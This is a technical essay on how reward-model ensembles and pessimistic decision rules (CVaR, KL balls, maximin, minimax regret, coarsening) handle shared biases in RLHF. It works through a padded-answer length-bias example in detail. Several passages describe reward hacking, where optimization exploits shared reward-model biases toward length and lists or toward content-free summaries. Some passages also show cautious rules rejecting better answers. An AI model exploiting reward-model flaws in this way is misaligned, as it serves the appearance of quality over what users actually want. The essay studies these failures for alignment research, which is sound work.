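Write the score that reward model i gives an answer as r* + b + eᵢ, where r* is the true reward, b is an error that every model shares and eᵢ is the model's own error. Put this into the entropic formula, and the terms that don't vary between models come straight out of the logarithm:

$$\tilde r = r^{*} + b - \lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-e_i/\lambda}\big]$$

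The shared error is unchanged at every value of λ, and also under the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues geometrically that disagreement measures only the part of the error specific to each judge. A shared error is harmless if it adds the same amount to every answer to a question, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest. If it varies between answers, as a bias toward longer answers does, optimization can still exploit it.

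Eisenstein and colleagues observed this. As training for helpfulness went on, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little content contains few mistakes. The ensemble made the same errors as its members. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly amplified that preference, but they did not prefer lists. So shared errors can come from the annotators, or from how similar models extrapolate to answers unlike any in their training data.

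Splitting the data doesn't help either. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained each member of an ensemble on a separate part of the comparisons and favoured answers the members agreed on. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The new method outperformed ordinary DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They also prove, for a finite list of prompts and answers, that the resulting policy can compete with any policy that the data cover well.

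The proof assumes that a Bradley–Terry model with the true reward produced the labels. In the length example, the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, but its reward is r* + b, so the theorem guarantees good performance on the wrong reward. If we split 10,000 clicks evenly among ten models, each will estimate that the long answer is about 1 point better, with a standard error of about 0.07. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 0.89, but the true difference is −1.

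Still, errors are rarely all shared. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models with the same foundation and training data disagreed about answers in chat, safety and reasoning by more than superficial noise would explain. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied ensembles of models that simulate users from different countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, yet their disagreement predicted well which estimated differences between countries were wrong, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

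Part of the reason is that 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled when the researchers compared two countries. With an ensemble of reward models, errors that affect every answer to a question equally also cancel when answers are compared. The error from length does not, because it is largest for the answers that the system might switch to.

### The penalty always favours the safe option

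Suppose a system has a default answer whose reward is known to be 0. Another answer has a true advantage of d, but the fitted advantage is d + b because people's choices are biased. A pessimistic system subtracts a penalty s and switches if

$$d + b - s > 0$$

It should switch if d is positive. The penalty corrects the bias exactly when s equals b, so choosing s means guessing the size and direction of the bias.

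In the length example, if the short answer is the default, the long answer has a true advantage of −1 and a fitted advantage of 1, so any penalty above 1 keeps the system on the short answer, which is the right one. If the long answer is the default, the short answer has a true advantage of 1 and a fitted advantage of −1, and a penalty lowers its score further. Pessimism therefore helps with the first default and entrenches the mistake with the second, even though the people, their clicks and their bias are the same in both cases.

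Brown and colleagues found that the safe option can be ambiguous, because two pessimistic objectives chose different routes through the same small grid of white and red cells. They gave BROIL a demonstration that stayed on the white cells, which left open how bad the red ones were. When they maximized CVaR alone, the system took a shortcut through a red cell. Some of the sampled reward functions penalized white cells too, and red ones only slightly more, so under those functions a long route through white cells scored worse than the shortcut. When they instead measured each policy's reward relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious version avoided red cells completely.

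A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find overrated answers, as in the optimizer's curse, even if underrated answers are just as common overall. With noisy labels, the variance among Coste and colleagues' reward models grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean drew the language model towards answers that one or two reward models happened to overrate.

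But overrating alone is a weak reason to stay with the default. Suppose there are 30 candidate answers whose true rewards and shared biases are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest fitted reward scores about 2.9 points above the average candidate, and half of that is bias. Its true reward is still about 1.4 points above average, so a system whose default is an average answer should switch. Staying with the default is better only when the bias grows faster than the true reward as the search continues, as happens in overoptimization.

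When the reward models share an error, the ordinary penalty for departing from earlier behaviour has an advantage over the variance penalty. It depends on how far the language model has moved, not on whether the reward models agree, so the shared error can't remove it. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the language model to move when the improvement is real.

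### The worst case depends on where zero is

Comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so each model in an ensemble may have a different one. In this invented example, two reward models score answers A and B, and then someone adds 5 points to all of the second model's scores.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Model 2 after adding 5 | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | **3** |
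| B | 1 | 1 | **1** | 6 | 1 |

Ranking by the minimum puts B first before the change and A first after it, although both versions of the second model predict the same clicks. A variance penalty with c = 0.5 reverses the ranking in the same way. Ranking by the mean puts A ahead by half a point both times.

Eisenstein and colleagues say that the minimum and median are meaningless if reward models set their zeros independently. They add a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero, which places the zero midway between the rewards of the two answers that annotators saw. Barla and colleagues instead take each ensemble member's score and subtract that member's average score for answers to the same prompt in the rest of the data.

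Either convention makes the scores comparable, but the choice between them also determines which answers count as safe under the rule. If zero is set midway between the scores of two answers, the rule penalizes disagreement about how much better an answer is than that midpoint. When both answers in the data are poor, the midpoint also represents poor quality.

Regret doesn't require such a convention, because any added constant cancels. In the table, A beats B by 2 under model 1, and B beats A by 1 under model 2, both before and after the change. The largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so minimax regret selects A both times. Measuring reward relative to a demonstrator, as BROIL can, also removes the constant.

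This solves only the problem of the zero point. If every reward model scores the long answer 1 point higher, choosing it has zero regret under all of them, whatever the person wants.

### What caution costs

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares robust value with robust regret in theory and experiment. It starts from one fitted reward model and, for each prompt, considers every set of rewards whose total distance from the fitted ones is at most δ. A policy gives answer i probability πᵢ, and answer i has fitted reward rᵢ.

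For robust value, the worst case spends the whole of δ on lowering the reward of the most probable answer. The policy therefore maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i$$

For robust regret, the worst case spends δ on *raising* the reward of an answer that the policy neglects, because that creates the largest missed opportunity. The policy minimizes

$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta \pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i$$

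The first penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, not on which answers it favours. The second depends most on answers that have high fitted rewards but are given low probability. For example, if three answers have fitted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and δ is 2, robust value splits the probability evenly between the first two answers, while robust regret gives the first 75% and the second 25%. If the fitted rewards are right, the average reward is 1.5 under robust value, 1.75 under robust regret and 2 under a policy that always chooses the first answer.

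Wang and colleagues prove that robust regret earns at least as much true reward as robust value whenever the fitted rewards put the answers in the correct order. A liking for length can break that condition. If the true order in the example is the reverse of the fitted one, robust regret earns 0.25 and robust value 0.5. As δ grows, both rules approach an even spread over every possible answer. For a language model that would mean writing nonsense, so neither rule has a safe option to fall back on. (The zero point plays no part here, because both rules start from one reward model and allow errors of the same total size whatever constant is added.)

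The experiments used a language model with half a billion parameters, trained on prompts from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. A small reward model supplied the training score, and a larger one, the "gold" judge, measured the result. The two agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold score during training, as an improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

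| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Robust regret, full version | **1.43** |
| GRPO, not robust | 1.27 |
| PPO, not robust | 1.20 |
| Robust regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with a variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Robust value | 0.79 |

Robust value did much worse than using no robustness. The full regret method did best, but it also spread its correction over several sampled answers instead of one and raised δ as the language model moved away from its starting point. Without these two refinements, the regret method scored below both non-robust methods. So switching from value to regret doesn't by itself explain the win over GRPO.

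The judge is also a reward model, so its scores would count as quality any bias that both reward models learned from human preferences. The researchers never trained the language model on the judge's scores, but they used the judge to set the initial δ and tune other settings, which a designer with only the original clicks couldn't do.

Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles matched or beat a single reward model, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments the ensembles lost to plain PPO. One likely reason is that Coste and colleagues compared scores at the end of a long optimization, when training against a single reward model had already made the true reward fall. Wang and colleagues compared peak scores, which give no credit for avoiding a later decline. Developers can stop at the peak only if they can tell when the true reward starts to fall, so those without a trustworthy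 judge may get more from pessimism than the table suggests.

### When the worst case deserves extra weight

Javed and colleagues give an example of why designers worry about relying on averages. A simulated robot can cross a grey patch on the way to its goal. The patch is grass, which might be harmless or might hide a hole. Their distribution for the value of crossing is as follows.

| Value of crossing | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
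|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The average is +5, so the expected-value rule favours crossing. The average over the worst 5% is −500, and a BROIL mixture with q at 5% avoids the patch unless the average gets more than 99% of the weight.

If these numbers are right, crossing is the better choice, because the −500 already reflects how bad the hole is. But if the chance of a hole is really 6%, and the extra point comes out of the 40% for the best outcome, the average falls to −0.5 and crossing becomes a mistake. When one outcome is ten times larger than the rest, an error of one percentage point in its probability can reverse the decision, and few designers can estimate the probability of a rare disaster that precisely. Here caution does protect against a wrong model, provided that the posterior includes the disaster.

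Irreversible harm strengthens the case for pessimism. A system that waits can learn from the next piece of feedback before it risks damage it can't undo. A full expected-value calculation would count the benefit of keeping options open, but the usual training objective scores each answer as though nobody would learn anything afterwards. A penalty on risky actions is a crude substitute for this missing term. The penalty is less useful for everyday choices such as the length of an answer, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it later.

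The defence also needs a fallback whose value the designer knows from another source. The fallback can be asking a person, keeping a tested procedure or declining to act, though each has drawbacks. A system with a confident but biased posterior will still reject the fallback. If the fallback is worth 4, and the reward models all score an answer at 5 when its true value is 2, no penalty on their disagreement will stop the system from giving that answer.

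Something other than disagreement has to trigger the caution. Wang and colleagues' growing δ could do this because it depends on how far the language model has moved from its starting point. A designer could also send a question to a person whenever the proposed answer is much longer than any that experts have audited. That rule would catch a system exploiting length even if all its reward models agreed, but only because the designer already suspected length was a problem.

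## One biased dataset worked through under each rule

Suppose two answers to a question are equally accurate, but one is padded. Let θ be the padded answer's reward minus the plain answer's. Padding makes the answer worse, so the true value, θ*, is −0.5. But people favor longer answers, which adds 1 point to the difference, so they choose as if θ were +0.5. With β = 1, the padded answer wins about 62% of the time, or 249 of 400 comparisons.

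That win rate is realistic. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and language models judge answers in many languages, found that when one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, the model judges chose it about 60% of the time and people chose it slightly more often. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but winning did not indicate that an answer was safer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a weaker length bias in its preference data, describing it as consistent but modest.

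The sign of θ* is harder to defend. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that thorough answers tend to be longer and that users sometimes ask for more detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using a language model to make correct answers to school maths problems wordier, up to an average of 477 words. It then assumes that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. The constructed case makes the stronger assumption that padding does harm.

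The designer doesn't know about the bias and starts with a normal prior for θ, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the normal approximation, the clicks alone give an estimate of log(249/151) = 0.500, with precision (1/variance) 400 × 0.6225 × 0.3775 = 94. The prior adds 1 to the precision, so the posterior has mean 0.500 × 94/95 = 0.495 and standard deviation 1/√95 = 0.103. The true θ is 9.7 standard deviations below the posterior mean.

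The plain answer's reward is 0 unless the table gives another value, so a rule chooses padding when the padded answer scores above 0. CVaR covers the worst 5% throughout. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus 2.063 standard deviations, by a formula given in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018). The plain answer is the right choice in every row except the last.

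| Rule | Settings | Score of the padded answer | Choice | What changed the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 400 clicks, w = 1 | 0.495 | Padded | Starting point |
| CVaR | 400 clicks, w = 1 | 0.283 | Padded | No change |
| Expected value | 400 clicks, w = 0.1 | 0.452 | Padded | No change |
| CVaR | 400 clicks, w = 0.1 | −0.19 | Plain | Lower w |
| CVaR | 4,000 clicks, w = 0.1 | 0.283 | Padded | More clicks at the same w |
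| CVaR | 4,000 clicks, coarsened with m = 50 | −0.12 | Plain | A cap on how much the clicks count |
| CVaR | 400 clicks, w = 0.1, padded answer set at 0 | 0, against −1.09 for plain | Padded | The zero point |
| KL ball | w = 1, C = 2 | 0.290 | Padded | No change |
| KL ball | w = 1, C = 47 | −0.50 | Plain | A much larger radius |
| Maximin | Bias between −1.2 and 1.2 | −0.69 at worst | Plain | Bounds on the bias |
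| Minimax regret | Bias between −1.2 and 1.2 | Regret of 0.69, against 1.68 for plain | Padded | Regret in place of reward |
| Maximin | Bias between 0 and 1.2 | −0.69 at worst | Plain | No change from the wider bounds |
| Minimax regret | Bias between 0 and 1.2 | Regret of 0.69, against 0.495 for plain | Plain | Knowing the sign of the bias |
| Expected value | Normal prior on the bias, mean 0.6, deviation 0.4 | −0.085 | Plain | An estimate of the bias |
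| CVaR | No bias, θ* = 0.3, 400 clicks, w = 0.1 | −0.35 | Plain (wrong) | Lower w |

### More caution about the same posterior

With w at 1, CVaR subtracts only 0.21 from the mean, too little to change the choice. Watson and Holmes suggest measuring how secure a decision is by shrinking the share of worst cases until CVaR stops favouring the option with the best average. Norton and colleagues study the same quantity under the name *buffered probability of exceedance*, the share of worst outcomes whose average equals a chosen threshold. In this example the choice changes only when the share falls to about two in a million, so the decision looks extremely secure even though it is wrong.

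The KL ball is falsely reassuring in the same way. Its worst mean falls below 0 only when C exceeds about 11.6, and reaches the true value only when C is about 47. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) proves that moving the mean of a normal distribution by k standard deviations requires a divergence of at least k²/2, and that only a normal distribution with the same spread achieves this minimum. Here k is 9.7, so no choice of distribution could reach the true value at a C below about 47.

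The *entropic value at risk*, a risk measure from finance, can express C as a probability. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) gives its formula for a normal distribution, which matches the worst mean in the ball if the tail probability is e^(−C). For C = 47, that probability is about 4 in 10²¹. A designer would be unlikely to choose such a level without already knowing the answer. Robert and Rousseau's warning about fixed radii and large datasets already applies at 400 clicks.

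A variance penalty does no better. The entropic rule from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, which subtracts the variance divided by 2λ, rejects padding only if λ is below about 0.011. The posterior variance here accurately measures sampling noise but does not reflect the bias.

### What tempering and coarsening change

At w = 0.1, the 400 clicks count as 40. The posterior mean falls only slightly, to 0.452, while the standard deviation triples to 0.310. Maximizing expected value still favors padding, and would at any positive w, because tempering moves the posterior mean toward the prior mean of 0 but not past it.

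CVaR now chooses the plain answer, and does so for any share of worst cases below about 18%. The weight the designer gives CVaR matters more than that share. BROIL, the mixture of CVaR and the average that Brown and colleagues proposed, chooses the plain answer only when the average has less than 29% of the weight. When the average has 80%, as in Javed and colleagues' litter-collecting robot, padding wins with a score of 0.32.

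More clicks undo the correction. If the padded answer wins 2,490 of 4,000 clicks, a w of 0.1 makes them count as 400, which restores the original posterior and its mistake. The mistake returns at about 760 clicks, even though the people and their bias haven't changed.

Coarsening prevents this. Setting m = 50 makes 400 clicks count as 44 and 4,000 clicks count as 49, which gives a CVaR of −0.15 and −0.12 respectively. For any m up to about 76, CVaR stays below 0 no matter how many clicks there are.

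But by Miller and Dunson's rule of thumb, an m of 50 allows for a shift of only about 10 percentage points in the win rate, and the bias shifted the rate by 24, from 38% to 62%. They also interpret m as a sample size, so that the coarsened posterior tolerates any θ that could plausibly have produced m clicks like the ones observed. At the true θ, padding would win about 19 of 50 comparisons, and the observed rate gives 31, a gap of 3.6 standard deviations. So the rule chose correctly because the posterior was wide enough to extend below 0, although the true θ was still far out in its tail.

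With m = 8, the truth would be plausible because the comparison would be between 3 wins and 5. But the posterior mean would be about 0.32, and a designer who maximizes expected value would still choose padding.

### Changing the zero point

CVaR's success at w = 0.1 also depended on fixing the plain answer's reward at 0, which made it the safe option. If the padded answer's reward is fixed at 0 instead, only the plain answer's reward is uncertain. Its mean is −0.452 and its CVaR is −1.09, so the rule chooses padding.

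Putting the zero midway between the two answers doesn't fix the rule. Each answer then has half of the uncertainty, so CVaR subtracts the same amount from both and picks the padded answer, which has the higher mean.

Barla and colleagues set the zero at the average reward of the answers in the data. With that zero, CVaR chooses the plain answer only if fewer than about 15% of those answers were padded, because the zero then lies close to the plain answer's reward. A designer who collected more padded answers to study the problem could therefore make CVaR choose the padded one.

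### Bounds on the bias

Suppose the designer knows that length might sway people by up to 1.2 points, but not in which direction. Each possible bias b gives a different posterior with a mean of roughly 0.5 − b, so the posterior means run from −0.69 to 1.68. A designer using maximin looks at the lower end and chooses the plain answer. A designer using minimax regret compares a possible loss of 0.69 from choosing padding with a possible loss of 1.68 from rejecting it, and chooses padding.

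Maximin chooses correctly here, but the clicks had little effect on its choice. Under these bounds, it would choose the plain answer unless padding won more than about 77% of comparisons. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves a more extreme result for a broad class of problems with normally distributed data. If the decision maker fixes a rule before seeing the data, a rule that ignores all of the data is optimal under maximin.

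Minimax regret fails because the bounds are symmetric. They allow for people disliking length as much as they may like it, so the midpoint of the possible biases is 0, and the rule makes the same choice as a designer who assumes no bias. If the designer knows that the bias lies between 0 and 1.2, the best case for padding falls to 0.495, and minimax regret chooses the plain answer. The narrower range doesn't affect maximin, because its worst case was already a bias of 1.2.

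The system could also randomize. Manski gives a formula for the shares that minimize the largest regret when a planner can split a population between two treatments. Applied to these answers, the formula sets the probability of choosing padding at 71% under the symmetric bounds and 42% under the bounds from 0 to 1.2. The largest regret falls to 0.49 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

Since the true loss from padding is 0.5, mixing lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.35 in the first case. In the second, it raises the loss from 0 to 0.21, because always choosing the plain answer was already right. Manski compares mixing to not putting all one's eggs in one basket, which makes sense for someone who can't tell which case they are in. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough uncertainty, every minimax-regret optimal rule sometimes randomizes.

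### A prior on the bias

Miller and Dunson recommend modeling how the data became corrupted, instead of coarsening, when that is easy to do. Suppose the designer thinks the bias is probably around 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting 0.6 from the fitted value of 0.500 leaves −0.100, with a variance of 0.16 from the bias and 0.011 from the clicks. Combining this with the prior on θ gives a posterior mean of −0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.38.

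Maximizing expected value now gives the plain answer. The true value is 1.1 standard deviations from the posterior mean, down from 9.7. Collecting ten times as many clicks barely changes the posterior.

The designer underestimated the bias but still made the right choice. Any expected bias above 0.5 would have led to the same choice, because the prior on θ is centred on 0. The spread of the bias prior affects how strongly the prior on θ pulls the posterior mean towards 0, but not the sign of that mean. A designer who expected a bias of 0.4 would have chosen padding, with a posterior mean of +0.086.

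Adding pessimism to this better posterior can make the decision worse. If the padded answer is set at 0, the plain answer has a mean of +0.085 but a CVaR of −0.70. Maximizing CVaR therefore selects the padded answer, even though the model has largely corrected for the bias.

### The cost when there is no bias

Now suppose length doesn't sway people, and the extra text is truly worth 0.3 points, perhaps because it includes an example. The longer answer wins 230 of 400 comparisons. At w = 0.1, the posterior has mean 0.274 and standard deviation 0.305. CVaR is −0.35, so the system rejects the better answer and loses 0.3 points each time.

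CVaR on the ordinary posterior would have scored the longer answer at 0.09 and accepted it. The low w that corrected the choice in the biased case causes the mistake here. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of coarsening is that the posterior is wider than it needs to be when the corruption is smaller than expected.

Most of the rules in the table are easier to compare by their margins. Each of these rules chooses padding only if the advantage fitted from the clicks alone exceeds a certain number, its margin, which is in effect a guess at the size of the bias.

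| Rule | Margin required |
|---|---|
| Expected value, any w | 0 |
| CVaR, 400 clicks, w = 1 | 0.21 |
| CVaR, 400 clicks, w = 0.1 | 0.74 |
| CVaR, 4,000 clicks, w = 0.1 | 0.21 |
| CVaR, 4,000 clicks, m = 50 | 0.65 |
| CVaR, 400 clicks, w = 0.1, padded answer set at 0 | −0.74 |
| Maximin, either set of bounds | 1.2 |
| Minimax regret, bias between −1.2 and 1.2 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, bias between 0 and 1.2 | 0.6 |
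| Expected value, bias prior with mean 0.6 | 0.6 |

A designer who uses CVaR with 400 clicks and w = 0.1 therefore makes the same choices as one who maximizes expected value and believes the average bias is 0.74. With 4,000 clicks, the implied belief drops to 0.21, although nothing about how people choose has changed. Caution and belief can be hard to tell apart from decisions alone. Robert and Rousseau recall a related remark by the statistician Herman Rubin that Bayesian decisions depend on the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product.

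The fitted advantage was 0.50 in the biased case and 0.30 in the unbiased one. A margin would have to be above 0.50 to reject padding in the first case and below 0.30 to accept the longer answer in the second. No single margin gets both right, because the worse answer won more often than the better one.

The prior on the bias fails in the same way. In the unbiased case, it gives a posterior mean of −0.25, so the better answer is rejected. Such overcorrection also happens in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods for reducing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

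To get both cases right, the designer needs evidence besides the win rate that distinguishes them, such as an expert audit. Suppose the audit estimates the bias at 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The posterior means are then −0.48 and +0.29, and expected value gives the right choice both times. CVaR also gives the right choice in the first case, but in the second it scores the longer answer at −0.16 and still rejects it.
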